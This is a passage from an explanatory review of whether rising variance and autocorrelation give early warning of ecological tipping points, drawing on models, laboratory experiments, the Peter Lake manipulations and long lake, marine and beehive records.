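Speed can also keep a system from tipping after it crosses a threshold. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, simulate a control parameter that rises through a range in which the original state doesn't exist. A slow rise tips the system, but if the rise is fast, the original state reappears before the system has moved far, and the system returns to it. A warning before this fast crossing would correctly indicate a bifurcation but still count as a false positive, because the system doesn't tip.

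The indicators also respond with a delay. In simulations in *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (2016), autocorrelation kept increasing after the control parameter had turned back from the fold. For fast changes, Ritchie and colleagues propose using a different warning based on how far the system's current state is from the boundary beyond which it will tip. Calculating that boundary requires a model of the system and a forecast of how conditions will change.

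### Shocks and chaotic collapses

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe lakes that switch between thick and thin cover of the invasive plant *Salvinia molesta*, which weevils eat. Regular floods drive the switches. Measuring the plant's recovery could at best show how vulnerable a lake is, not when the next flood will come. A shock and a gradual loss of stability can also coincide. Some researchers suspect that climate change had already brought ecosystems close to a threshold before the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. If so, a genuine signal might have preceded the collapse even though the impact, an unrelated event, triggered it.

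Other shifts happen without a shock or a bifurcation. In a model of coastal animals whose larvae drift along the shore, the population takes thousands of years to settle down. Until then, it can cycle regularly or fluctuate chaotically for long periods and switch between the two within a few years, even though conditions stay the same.

The derivation also assumes that the system starts near a steady state. A chaotic system never settles or repeats itself, even without noise, and small differences between starting points grow. Its movement can still stay within bounds indefinitely if conditions hold, but a small change in conditions can make its range of movement touch an unstable state or cycle. This event, called a crisis, can destroy the whole regime. Because neighbouring paths separate even before the crisis, the system has no simple rate of return that falls to zero as the crisis approaches.

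In the best-known example, published in 2010, Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham simulated a food chain of three species that moved among six patches. A small increase in environmental randomness drove the top predator extinct, but Boettiger and colleagues report that neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changed as the collapse approached. In a model that Sebastian Schreiber published in 2003, a chaotic prey population dies out when predation becomes too heavy. Its variance falls before the collapse while its autocorrelation rises.

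Chaotic systems can still give warning. In *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024) tested a range of indicators on 16 transitions in a noise-free model of four competing species. The indicators performed well for most of the transitions, including some without slowing down, because the size and shape of the fluctuations changed gradually with the control parameter. But no single pattern held across all the transitions, so a user would need to know in advance which change to look for.

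### When the measurements miss the slowing

Few instruments measure exactly the combination of variables that slows near a fold. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) study a measurement that mixes a variable approaching a fold with another that fluctuates steadily and has no part in the transition. If the two variables are independent, the variance of the measurement is the sum of their contributions.

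In the earlier fold example, with a noise strength of 0.05, the variance rises tenfold, to 0.0063, as μ falls from 1 to 0.01. If the stable variable adds a constant 0.0063, the measured variance rises only from 0.0069 to 0.0125. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use a 50 per cent rise to illustrate when a signal might become detectable. The variance of the slowing variable alone would rise by that much by μ = 0.44, but the measured variance does so only at μ = 0.024. At that point, noise would tip the system after about 1,000 time units on average.

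An analyst who overlooked the stable variable would also misjudge the distance to the fold. At μ = 0.01, they would infer from the measured variance that the system had gone 70 per cent of the way, when it had gone 99 per cent. Any measurement that includes some of the slowing variable will eventually show the signal, because in the theory that variable's contribution keeps growing and the stable variable's does not. But the signal may come too late to use, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that its absence is not evidence that a system is far from a threshold.

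Noise can hide the loss of stability even more thoroughly when it doesn't push the system in the direction in which recovery is weakening. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. They raised the predator's death rate in small steps until the predators collapsed at a fold. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) gave no warning in the predators or the adult prey, whichever populations the noise affected. It rose in the juvenile prey when noise affected them directly or affected all three groups independently. When noise affected only the adult prey, or all three groups in the same way, no group showed a warning, and autocorrelation fell in all of them.

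Each estimate came from 50,000 time units, so a shortage of data does not explain the missing warning. Near the fold, the direction in which recovery slowed was almost entirely a change in the number of juveniles. Disturbances to the adults set off oscillations in other directions, and these died out faster as the collapse approached. Fisheries often count only older fish, so a survey could miss the one group that shows the slowing. Boerlijst and colleagues found silent collapses in published models that have some experimental support, but they leave open how common they are in nature.

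### Noise that imitates a threshold

Stronger noise raises variance but not autocorrelation. Ritchie and Sieber cite an argument by Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen that only a rise in both indicators is good evidence of an approaching fold. This rule helps prevent false alarms from stronger noise but not from redder noise.

Red noise has a memory: each push resembles the ones just before it, as a warm day often follows another. Let the memory fade at a rate β, and let λ be the recovery rate as before. With one measurement per time unit, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of

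(λe^(−β) − βe^(−λ))/(λ − β).

If λ stays at 1 while β falls from 10 to 0.5, the system's stability does not change, but the memory of the noise lengthens from 0.1 to 2 time units and the autocorrelation rises from 0.41 to 0.85. With white noise, the autocorrelation in the fold equation reaches 0.82 only when the system has covered 99 per cent of the distance to its threshold. If the variance of the noise stays the same, the system's own variance also rises more than sevenfold. Autocorrelation and variance therefore both rise strongly with no threshold ahead. This could happen in a lake if its weather became more persistent.

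Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, try to avoid this problem by estimating the slope of the restoring force itself. Flaws in the record also cause errors, and *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* examines two common ones.

Choosing cases because they tipped also creates false signals. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports that Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings found more false positives among simulated systems that had jumped purely by chance. This is probably because a jump often begins with a long excursion towards the ridge, where the pull back to the stable state is weak. The last part of the record then looks slow and variable, although the landscape has not changed.

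### Smooth changes, abrupt changes and the end of a branch

A system's recovery from disturbances can genuinely slow down without a jump following. Consider the equation dx/dt = h + bx − x³, where h is the control parameter and b is the strength of a positive feedback. With b = −0.2, there is one stable state for every h. As h rises from −1.2 to 1.2, x moves smoothly from −1 to 1, and it moves back if h falls. The recovery rate is 3x² + 0.2, so it drops from 3.2 to 0.2 at the midpoint (h = 0) and then rises back to 3.2. For weak noise, the variance rises 16-fold by the midpoint.

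With b = 0.2 the system has two stable states when h is close to zero, and x jumps from −0.26 to 0.52 as h passes 0.034. Just before the jump, at h = 0, the recovery rate is 0.4. The smooth system recovers at half that rate at the same h, so it gives the stronger warning. Sonia Kéfi and co-workers showed the same problem in a grazing model. Boettiger and colleagues note that the indicators rise to a rounded peak in a smooth transition and a sharp one at a bifurcation, but the two may be impossible to tell apart while the indicators are still rising, which is when a warning would be useful.

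Some true bifurcations are also gradual. Thompson and Sieber classify bifurcations as safe when the new state grows smoothly out of the old one and dangerous when the system jumps to a distant state. A steady population that begins to oscillate may start with tiny cycles, and one that runs out of food may shrink smoothly to zero. Both can recover more slowly from disturbances beforehand, as a lake does near a fold. A manager therefore can't tell from a signal whether to expect a collapse or a change that is easy to reverse.

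Physicists know slowing down and large fluctuations best from continuous transitions, such as a magnet gradually losing its magnetism as it warms. Freezing water changes discontinuously and gives no comparable sign. Some abrupt transitions can still give warning, including the fold, also known as a saddle-node bifurcation. *Theoretical analysis for critical fluctuations of relaxation trajectory near a saddle-node bifurcation* (2010) describes it as the simplest system that combines a discontinuous change with critical fluctuations.

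The apparent contradiction arises because whether recovery slows before a jump depends on where the jump occurs. As the control parameter changes, a stable state traces out a branch that ends at the fold. A system that stays on the branch to its end recovers more and more slowly from disturbances, because its valley flattens. A system that jumps earlier moves between two stable states, and its recovery may have changed very little. Water usually freezes this way, when a seed of ice forms and spreads through liquid that would still have recovered from smaller disturbances.

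Large areas are especially prone to early jumps because a local change can spread. In a dry grassland, a bare patch may expand into the vegetation around it. *Predicting catastrophic shifts* (2015) explains that this depends on the Maxwell point, where the vegetated and bare states are equally stable. Beyond that point, large bare patches grow, even though undisturbed vegetation could persist until the fold. Boettiger and colleagues point out that the Maxwell point can be far from the fold, so the whole grassland may turn to desert without first showing critical slowing down. In such cases, mapping whether bare patches are expanding may be more useful than tracking the variance of total plant cover.

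## Do the signals appear when researchers push a system over a threshold?

In most published experiments, variance or autocorrelation rose before the population collapsed or the lake changed state. But the lake experiments come mostly from one research group working on a few small lakes in northern Michigan, and a laboratory study published in 2025 found the signals almost as often in populations kept away from a threshold as in populations pushed over one.

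### Laboratory populations

In 2010 John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually reduced the food supply of water fleas (*Daphnia magna*) and kept other populations on constant food for comparison. They detected slowing down before the underfed populations became unable to sustain themselves. Two years later, Lei Dai and co-workers grew yeast on sucrose and diluted the cultures every day. Yeast break down sucrose outside their cells and share the resulting sugars, so a culture that becomes too sparse cannot feed itself. This feedback produces a fold, which Dai's team mapped by starting cultures at different densities and seeing which survived. As they increased the dilution, fluctuations in density became larger and lasted longer.

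Also in 2012, Annelies Veraart and co-workers measured recovery directly in cyanobacteria. The cells shade one another, so a dense culture can survive light that would kill a sparse one. The researchers slowly raised the light level, removed some of the cells from time to time, and found that the culture took longer to grow back as it approached collapse. This is probably the cleanest test of the theory, because it doesn't infer recovery from background fluctuations, but it is hard to repeat outdoors. Dakos and colleagues point out that measuring recovery requires a well-defined disturbance and a known equilibrium, and a real ecosystem may have neither.

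In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016) built a model from growth rates measured in the laboratory. The model slowed down near a temperature threshold that they had tested experimentally. This supports the theory less directly, because the slowing occurred in the model.

Other experiments have looked for warnings in individual organisms as well as in population counts. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, studied *Didinium*, a single-celled predator. They fed each population about 300 prey a day for 18 days, then switched to four different feeding regimes, and found that including body size improved predictions of collapse. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*,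 gradually polluted populations of *Paramecium*, also single-celled, until they collapsed, and saw a predictable sequence of changes, including slower movement. Such signs may be useful to someone who knows the species well, but no general mechanism makes them appear before every transition, so they lack the generality that is the main attraction of variance and autocorrelation.

The most serious negative result comes from *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*. The experiment used eight *Daphnia* populations and a gut parasite that cannot establish itself at 10°C. The researchers kept four populations at that temperature as controls and warmed the other four by 0.5°C every 15 days. On day 60, the warmed populations reached 12°C, the temperature at which a model predicted that each infection would begin to cause more than one new infection. The researchers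 examined only 12 animals from each population at a time.

Over the first 60 days, Kendall's τ for variance was 0.28, 0.73, 0.79 and 0.76 in the warmed populations and 0.05, −0.10, 0.73 and 0.77 in the controls. The rise passed all four of the study's significance tests in two warmed populations and one control. These values of τ give an AUC of 0.69, but with only four populations in each group, chance would produce an AUC at least that high about a quarter of the time. The variance rose steeply in two of the controls only because samples that had contained no infected animals began to contain one occasionally.

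The researchers suspect that their sparse sampling obscured the signals, but their simulations suggest that it is only part of the problem. They simulated 1,000 warmed and 1,000 constant-temperature populations and calculated the indicators from complete counts. Variance still had an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.63, depending on the window and the period analysed, and autocorrelation never exceeded 0.52. The average number of infected animals did better, at 0.65 to 0.69. When the researchers added their sampling scheme to the simulations, the AUC for variance fell to 0.46.

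Another likely reason is that the warming was too fast for the method. The parasite's spores survived for about 35 days on average in the experimental tanks, so the populations had less than two spore lifetimes to show a trend. The threshold is also a gradual one, where an epidemic can start small. The result shows that the signals fail easily when the system responds slowly and the record is short, as is common in real outbreaks. It therefore doesn't contradict the yeast or cyanobacteria experiments.

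### More bass in Peter Lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on Peter Lake in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The researchers left neighbouring Paul Lake alone as a reference. The two had been a single lake until researchers built a dike between them. At the start, small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, while largemouth bass, which eat smaller fish, dominated Paul Lake. The researchers set out to make Peter Lake more like Paul Lake. They expected the bass to eat the small fish or drive them into the shallows. Larger zooplankton would then become more common and graze more heavily on the algae, causing both zooplankton and algae to fluctuate.

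Peter Lake had 39 adult bass at the start of 2008. The researchers added 12 that July and another 30 in two batches the following summer. The bass also produced about 1,300 young that summer. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll, the pigment used to measure algae.

Carpenter and colleagues calculated the indicators from daily chlorophyll measurements in 28-day windows. In July 2009 the recovery rate in Peter Lake was close to zero and autocorrelation was close to 1. Variance was high for most of that year, at times far above its level in Paul Lake. These signs appeared about 13 months before the lakes converged. In sensor readings taken every five minutes, slow fluctuations became stronger relative to fast ones, which is another form of the same signal. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Early Warning Indicators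 Predict Ecological “Cliff”* (2013) reports that a later analysis of sensor data from the lake also found warnings more than a year ahead in some cases.

The lead time runs to the end of the transition, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings appeared while the transition was already under way. Someone hoping to prevent it from starting would have had much less notice, and perhaps none. The recovery rate and the day-to-day correlation in chlorophyll also amount to the same evidence, since the researchers calculated the first from the second.

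The kind of threshold Peter Lake crossed is also unclear. A statistical test rejected a purely linear explanation for the fluctuations in Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not in Paul Lake, the reference lake (p = 0.184). This is consistent with a regime shift, but the researchers say they don't know the precise mechanism. The comparison with Paul Lake makes regional weather an unlikely cause, but the experiment had only one treated lake.

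### Fertilised lakes

The same group then fertilised Peter Lake and nearby Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015, *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*). Each lake received 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day, along with nitrogen, while Paul Lake again served as the reference. The researchers counted an indicator as a warning if it rose more than two standard deviations above its level in Paul Lake.

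Cyanobacteria bloomed in Peter Lake after 70 days of fertilisation. Autocorrelation and standard deviation had both given warnings more than 55 days earlier. In Tuesday Lake, autocorrelation gave a warning after about 14 days and standard deviation after 80, but cyanobacteria never bloomed.

Carpenter and colleagues count this as two correct forecasts, one of a bloom and one of no bloom, because they interpret the two indicators together. Autocorrelation alone would have given a false positive in Tuesday Lake. It also rose at about the same time in both lakes, which suggests it may have reflected the fertiliser more than the approach of a threshold. Using both indicators avoided the false positive in this case, but two lakes are too few to show that the combination works in general.

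*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six whole-lake fertilisations, which probably include those two. Five led to blooms. In all but one case, at least one indicator gave a warning before the peak in chlorophyll, and more warnings came before larger blooms. The lead time ranged from one day to 61 days. One day might be enough to close a beach but is hardly enough to stop a bloom. The researchers followed two statistics for several variables, including algal pigments and dissolved oxygen. Counting a rise in any one of these combinations as a warning makes warnings more likely whether or not a bloom is coming, and one fertilisation without a bloom is far too few to estimate the rate of false positives.

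Spatial indicators also worked in at least one experiment. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found the expected changes in variance and autocorrelation across a lake before an induced bloom, and no such changes in an unfertilised lake. Currents could have hidden the signal by mixing away differences between parts of the lake.

### Stopping the fertiliser

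All these experiments tested whether a signal appears. *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017) describes a 2015 experiment in which Michael Pace and co-workers tested what happens when someone acts on the signal. They fertilised Peter Lake, planning to stop when the indicators exceeded preset limits. They fertilised a second lake without interruption and left a third unfertilised.

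The researchers began fertilising Peter Lake on 1 June, at the same daily dose of phosphorus as before, and stopped on 29 June (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*). Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH then fell quickly to levels like those in the unfertilised lake, while the continuously fertilised lake had a large bloom. Pace told Samarrai (2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*) that the warning had come more than two weeks before the bloom.

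This experiment tested a whole decision rule (an indicator, a limit and an action), and the rule worked. It is harder to judge how much the indicator contributed, because stopping the fertiliser after four weeks might have prevented a large bloom whatever the reason for stopping. To find out, the researchers would have needed other lakes where they stopped on a fixed date, or when chlorophyll itself passed some level. They had one lake per treatment, and Tuesday Lake had already shown that two lakes can respond very differently to the same dose.

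Using sensor data, Batt and colleagues found that chlorophyll in Peter Lake had its main peak in mid-June and was already low when fertilisation stopped, so the intervention may not explain the whole decline. They also compared autocorrelation in Peter and Paul Lakes at intervals from five minutes to two days. At every interval, the gap between the lakes widened sharply in the second half of June. The result therefore didn't depend on choosing exactly the right interval, which is useful for designing a monitoring programme.

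But at the shorter intervals the gap tended to keep growing until late August, almost two months after fertilisation stopped. The 28-day window can explain only about four weeks of that delay, because after that it no longer included data from before the stop. If autocorrelation simply measured how close the lake was to a bloom, it should have fallen as the lake recovered.

The action in the trial was also unusually easy, because a researcher can stop adding fertiliser in a day, whereas a water authority may need years to reduce runoff from farms. Peter Lake also recovered far faster than Lake Veluwe, which suggests either that the researchers stopped before the lake crossed a threshold or that its bloom had little hysteresis. Pace told Samarrai that the method can help where managers can cut nutrients or treat the algae rapidly, but that reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

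### Why experiments favour the method

Carpenter and colleagues say they designed their bass experiment to maximise the chance of detecting a signal, and they call its conditions ideal. They knew what was driving the change and applied that driver slowly compared with the plankton's response. Algae reproduce within hours or days and zooplankton within days or weeks, so the populations had time to adjust as the bass increased.

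People who monitor a lake may not know what is driving it, let alone how fast it can respond. Phosphorus in sediment, for example, can take decades to stabilize after a change. Batt and colleagues simulated a lake in which phosphorus input rose steadily for 200 years and passed a fold. Autocorrelation increased, as theory predicts, but the lake lagged so far behind its equilibrium that it did not jump abruptly before the simulation ended.

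The experiments also had exceptionally dense data. In 2015 each lake had two sets of sensors taking readings every five minutes, and staff cleaned them daily and calibrated them weekly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* reports Carpenter's own caution that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes find that many ecological records are too short or too coarse. Dense data is the easiest of an experiment's advantages to buy, since automatic sensors are now common.

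A reference lake is harder to find, because few lakes have an undisturbed neighbour with a similar shape and the same weather. The Atlantic Ocean has no comparable ocean to serve as a reference. Autocorrelation in Paul Lake had its own peak around 19 June 2015, though nobody had fertilised the lake. An analyst with only that record might have mistaken the rise for a warning.

Finally, the researchers had good reason to expect a transition. They knew from earlier experiments in the same lakes and a model calibrated to Peter Lake what the bass would probably do and when to look for signals. Even then, they couldn't be sure of crossing a threshold. *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data* describes nutrient additions in five years, with results that ranged from no bloom to substantial blooms.

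Still, the base rate of transitions was far higher than in ordinary monitoring. An alarm that always went off would have been right in five of the six fertilisations that Wilkinson and colleagues report. It is therefore unsurprising that the signals have a weaker record outside experiments, as O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found in lakes that nobody had manipulated (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*).

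## How often are the signals right in ecological monitoring data?

In tests on long ecological records, rising variance and autocorrelation are usually little better than guessing at predicting transitions. The published literature looks far more favourable, partly because most studies examine only systems already known to have tipped.

### Records chosen because they tipped

About 68 per cent of the papers that Dakos and colleagues reviewed reported success, usually in finding a signal before a shift that had already happened. The review also contains weak evidence of selective reporting. It covers 65 kinds of indicator, 44 of which appeared in only one paper. Among the rest, the less common ones mostly succeeded, while variance and autocorrelation, which have been tested far more often, produced every kind of result. Researchers may be more likely to publish a new indicator when it works,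 but an indicator built for one system may also suit that system better.

A study without stable systems can't count false positives. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) describe a subtler problem in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. A chance jump is improbable in any one lake, but a researcher who searches historical records for abrupt shifts will pick out the lakes where one occurred. They compare this to a Californian criminal case in which an expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The court convicted a man who matched it, and the state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. An innocent match is not so remarkable if someone has searched millions of people for one.

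To test whether this matters, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. The researchers calculated Kendall's τ for variance and autocorrelation over the 500 observations before each collapse. Both tended to rise more than in a random sample of runs, and a second model showed the same bias.

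Boettiger and Hastings argue that a rise before a real collapse should not count as a success, because at the moment of the forecast the pull back to the population's usual size had not weakened and the population was still likely to survive. An analyst cannot remove the bias by cutting off the record before the final excursion, since in a real system nobody knows exactly where the equilibrium lies or whether it is moving. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold worked better and gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they do not claim that it is immune to the bias. Replicated experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose the populations before anyone knows which will collapse.

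### Long records from lakes and the North Sea

A fair test has to include records whether or not they ended in a transition. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) used 126 series on 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds. The data came from the North Sea, Loch Leven in Scotland and several lakes in north-west England, and covered between 25 and 264 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each series and marked a turning point wherever the trend changed between rising, falling and flat. They counted a change in an indicator as a correct warning if a turning point followed within ten years.

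For variance, 9 per cent of the 170 cases were true positives, 53 per cent were false positives and 38 per cent were false negatives. About 15 per cent of the alarms therefore preceded a turning point, and about 20 per cent of the turning points had an alarm before them. Autocorrelation did slightly better, at about 21 and 24 per cent. The cases leave out stretches with neither an alarm nor a turning point, so the 53 per cent is not the share of stable records that gave a false alarm. Of the 35 series with turning points, only two had alarms whose timing matched the turning points more closely than random dates would, which is about as many as chance would produce.

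Parts of this design put the method at a disadvantage. Burthe and colleagues counted both the start and the end of a rise in an indicator as signals, so one rise with no turning point after it could produce two false positives. A turning point can also be as mild as a growing population levelling off, which requires no bifurcation.

In the same year, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues published *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, a study of five lakes, including Lake Veluwe and Lake Zwemlust, where experts had good reason to suspect a critical transition. They chose measurements that should matter to each transition, such as the biomass of a particular group of algae, and obtained 16 time series leading up to a shift. They looked for trends in autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the strength of slow fluctuations relative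 to fast ones.

At least one of the four indicators changed as expected in 14 of the 16 series. If coin tosses decided the direction of each trend, this would happen in 15 series on average. Of the 64 trends, 36 went in the expected direction, compared with 32 by chance. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five series, compared with four by chance. These comparisons are rough because the four indicators aren't independent, but the surrogate tests also gave little evidence of a signal. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of the comparisons with artificial series that had no approaching transition.

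In Lake Veluwe, all four indicators failed when applied to the amount of light blocked by matter other than algae, although such matter was the main obstacle to light in the years before the lake cleared. Gsell and colleagues also shortened each record to see how early the signals would have been visible. In 17 instances, the trend already had the expected sign in the shortest record they tried, which covered three years. These may be very early warnings, but managers cannot use a signal that is present from the start to decide when to act. The researchers had no comparable lakes without a transition, so they could not measure how often the same trends appear in stable lakes.

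O'Brien and colleagues included such comparisons in their test of plankton records from nine lakes. They first checked which of the abrupt shifts were critical transitions. A shift qualified only if plankton density jumped both over time and when plotted against environmental conditions, measured by temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. The densities also had to form two clusters, and the lake had to have been in both states under similar conditions, which suggests hysteresis. Each lake had one record for phytoplankton, the drifting algae, and one for zooplankton, the small animals that graze on them. Only four of the 18 records qualified, each from a different lake, so in those four lakes one group of plankton went through a critical transition while the other didn't. Whether a lake appears to have tipped can therefore depend on which group is counted.

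The researchers then split the records by genus, which gave 44 series approaching a critical transition and 242 that weren't. They tried up to 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasons, and kept the one that was most often right in the lakes that tipped. A lake manager can't choose a method this way without already knowing the outcome, so the results are close to a best case.

Indicators that combined several genera and used expanding windows did best, classifying a series correctly with a probability of 0.59 on monthly data and 0.71 on yearly data, where guessing would give 0.5. The uncertainty ranges, 0.38 to 0.77 for monthly data and 0.47 to 0.87 for yearly data, both include 0.5, so neither result is clearly better than guessing. The yearly result also comes from very short series, since the median record lasted 17 years and so gives only 17 yearly averages. The traditional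 approach, which analyses one series at a time in a rolling window, had a probability of only 0.29 on yearly data.

The neural network EWSNet gave the most lopsided results. In its standard form, it flagged 92 per cent of the monthly series that were approaching a transition but correctly gave no alarm for only 20 per cent of the others. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version that first rescales every series to run from 1 to 2. With this routine change of scale, the network flagged only 12 per cent of the series approaching a transition and correctly gave no alarm for 77 per cent of the others.

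The researchers suggest that the standard form of the model could still be useful where missing a transition is worse than intervening unnecessarily. But it flagged 80 per cent of the series with no transition ahead, so acting on its warnings would be little better than always intervening. Its developers recommend retraining it on data resembling the target system. The researchers did not do this because they wanted to test it as a general tool and would have had trouble generating suitable data for each lake.

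### Ten beehives

Lake records are often short and sparse. The honeybee data that Proverbio and colleagues analysed are a useful check on whether better instruments help, because sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The hives were in northern Italy in 2018. Five colonies had heavy infestations of the mite *Varroa destructor* and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five for mites, and they survived.

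The researchers calculated each indicator from daily averages and again from the full data:

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A steady fall in mean temperature separated the two groups better than variance or autocorrelation, the two statistics drawn from the theory of critical transitions. But with five hives in each group, chance alone would produce an AUC of 0.66 or more about a quarter of the time, so the data don't establish that mean temperature works as a predictor or that it is better than the other two. They do make it unlikely that variance or autocorrelation is a strong predictor in hives like these.

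Proverbio and colleagues also tried using the fall in mean temperature as an alarm, with a cut-off chosen to suit the same hives. In the 20-minute data, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives. In the daily data, it went off in all five colonies that survived but only three of the five that collapsed. Hives cool in autumn whether or not the colony is dying, which probably explains many of these false alarms. The researchers point out that even an imperfect warning a month ahead could be worth having if it allows preventive action. But an alarm that goes off in every hive doesn't help a beekeeper choose which ones to treat.

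The theory does apply to bees in one respect. In the colony models the researchers examined, a rising death rate among foragers leads to a bifurcation, and recovery slows beforehand. The colony shrinks steadily towards zero instead of jumping, which helps explain why an average might be a better guide than a variance. In their simulation of one model, a year of data produced no lasting significant trend at any sampling interval from a tenth of a day to 200 days. With a much longer record, the trend became significant only after about 1,600 days. An infested colony can collapse within one or two years, so more frequent readings would not solve the problem.

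Temperature is also an indirect measure of a colony's strength. Bees keep the hive close to 35°C in summer, and in several hives the temperature held steady while the number of bees fell. Counting the bees means inspecting every comb at night, which is too slow and disruptive to do often enough.

### What an alarm is worth

When transitions are rare, even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of lakes will tip within a decade, and a signal appears in 80 per cent of those lakes and 20 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 lakes, the signal would appear in 40 of the 50 that will tip and 190 of the 950 that won't, so only about 17 per cent of the 230 alarms would be correct. The signal would have to appear in only about 4 per cent of the stable lakes for half of the alarms to be correct.

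A base rate of 5 per cent per decade is not an especially pessimistic assumption. In the series that Burthe and colleagues studied, turning points of all kinds averaged about 0.18 per decade, and critical transitions are presumably rarer. The next table keeps the base rate at 5 per cent and compares this imaginary signal with monthly results from O'Brien and colleagues. The second row shows the indicator with the best overall balance in their study. It is based on the combination of genera whose fluctuations are most strongly autocorrelated.

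| Signal | Tipping systems flagged | Stable systems cleared | Chance of tipping if flagged | Chance of tipping if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary signal | 80% | 80% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Best single indicator | 62% | 49% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| EWSNet, standard | 92% | 20% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| EWSNet, rescaled | 12% | 77% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

An alarm from the imaginary signal raises the estimated risk from 5 to 17 per cent. That would be a good reason to inspect the lake, but would not justify an expensive restoration on its own. An alarm from the best single indicator barely changes the estimate. An alarm from the rescaled network would be mildly reassuring, since the lakes it flags are less likely to tip than the others.

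Repeated monitoring makes a false alarm more likely. If a stable lake has a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm at each assessment, and the assessments are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five assessments is 67 per cent. Real assessments often share data, which lowers this figure, but anyone who keeps monitoring a stable lake should still expect a false alarm eventually.

### Were these the right transitions?

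Perhaps the tests were unfair because many of the shifts weren't critical transitions, and the theory doesn't predict a signal before other kinds of shift. The best evidence for this view comes from *Early warning signals of declining resilience and abrupt transitions in ocean ecosystems* (Litzow and Hunsicker, 2016), which collected 37 tests of the signals outside laboratories, covering 25 systems. Researchers had demonstrated nonlinear dynamics in only six of those systems. All eight tests on those six were positive, whereas tests on the other systems gave mixed results.

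They also analysed eight series from the north-east Pacific, including copepods (small crustaceans), salmon and the lengths of young cod. In four of them, the relationship between the climate and the animals differed before and after a shift, as hysteresis would produce. Taken together, those four showed the expected signals (p < 0.00001), and the other four did not (p = 0.67). But the first result is probably strong mostly because of one series, which tracked how far north the animals caught in Bering Sea trawl surveys were living. That series alone had a p-value below 0.00001, and only one of the other seven was significant at the 0.05 level. Six systems and four series are also a small basis for a general rule, and the published tests may be subject to the same selection as the rest of the literature.

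The argument explains the results of Burthe and colleagues better than those of the other studies. The turning points Burthe and colleagues used probably included many changes unrelated to a threshold. Theory does predict signals before some gradual transitions, as they reply, but a population can change direction without any bifurcation. Gsell and colleagues, by contrast, chose lakes where a critical transition was likely, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only shifts that passed several checks for one. The signals did badly in both studies. Neither study could prove that its transitions were critical, but both used lakes, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes regard shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the strongest reason to expect slowing down. They see much less reason to expect it in coral reefs, where heatwaves, storms and disease often cause the shift.

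The fuller account of the Pacific work, *Early warning signals, nonlinearity, and signs of hysteresis in real ecosystems*, recommends testing for nonlinearity or hysteresis before using the signals, but many of its own time series were too short for a formal test of nonlinearity. Hysteresis is even harder to establish in advance because, as O'Brien and colleagues explain, it becomes visible only when conditions ease after a shift and the system fails to return along the same path. A manager who has seen that happen already knows roughly where the threshold is and has less need of a generic warning.

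Alena Gsell told Resource (2017), a Dutch university magazine, that her team had used weekly or fortnightly samples, and that instruments recording every day or hour might gradually improve the results. This is plausible for plankton, which can pass through several generations between monthly samples. However, her team found no relationship between how often a lake was sampled and how often the indicators failed. They compared only fortnightly and monthly data, so this result doesn't show whether hourly data would help.

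### Measuring resilience instead

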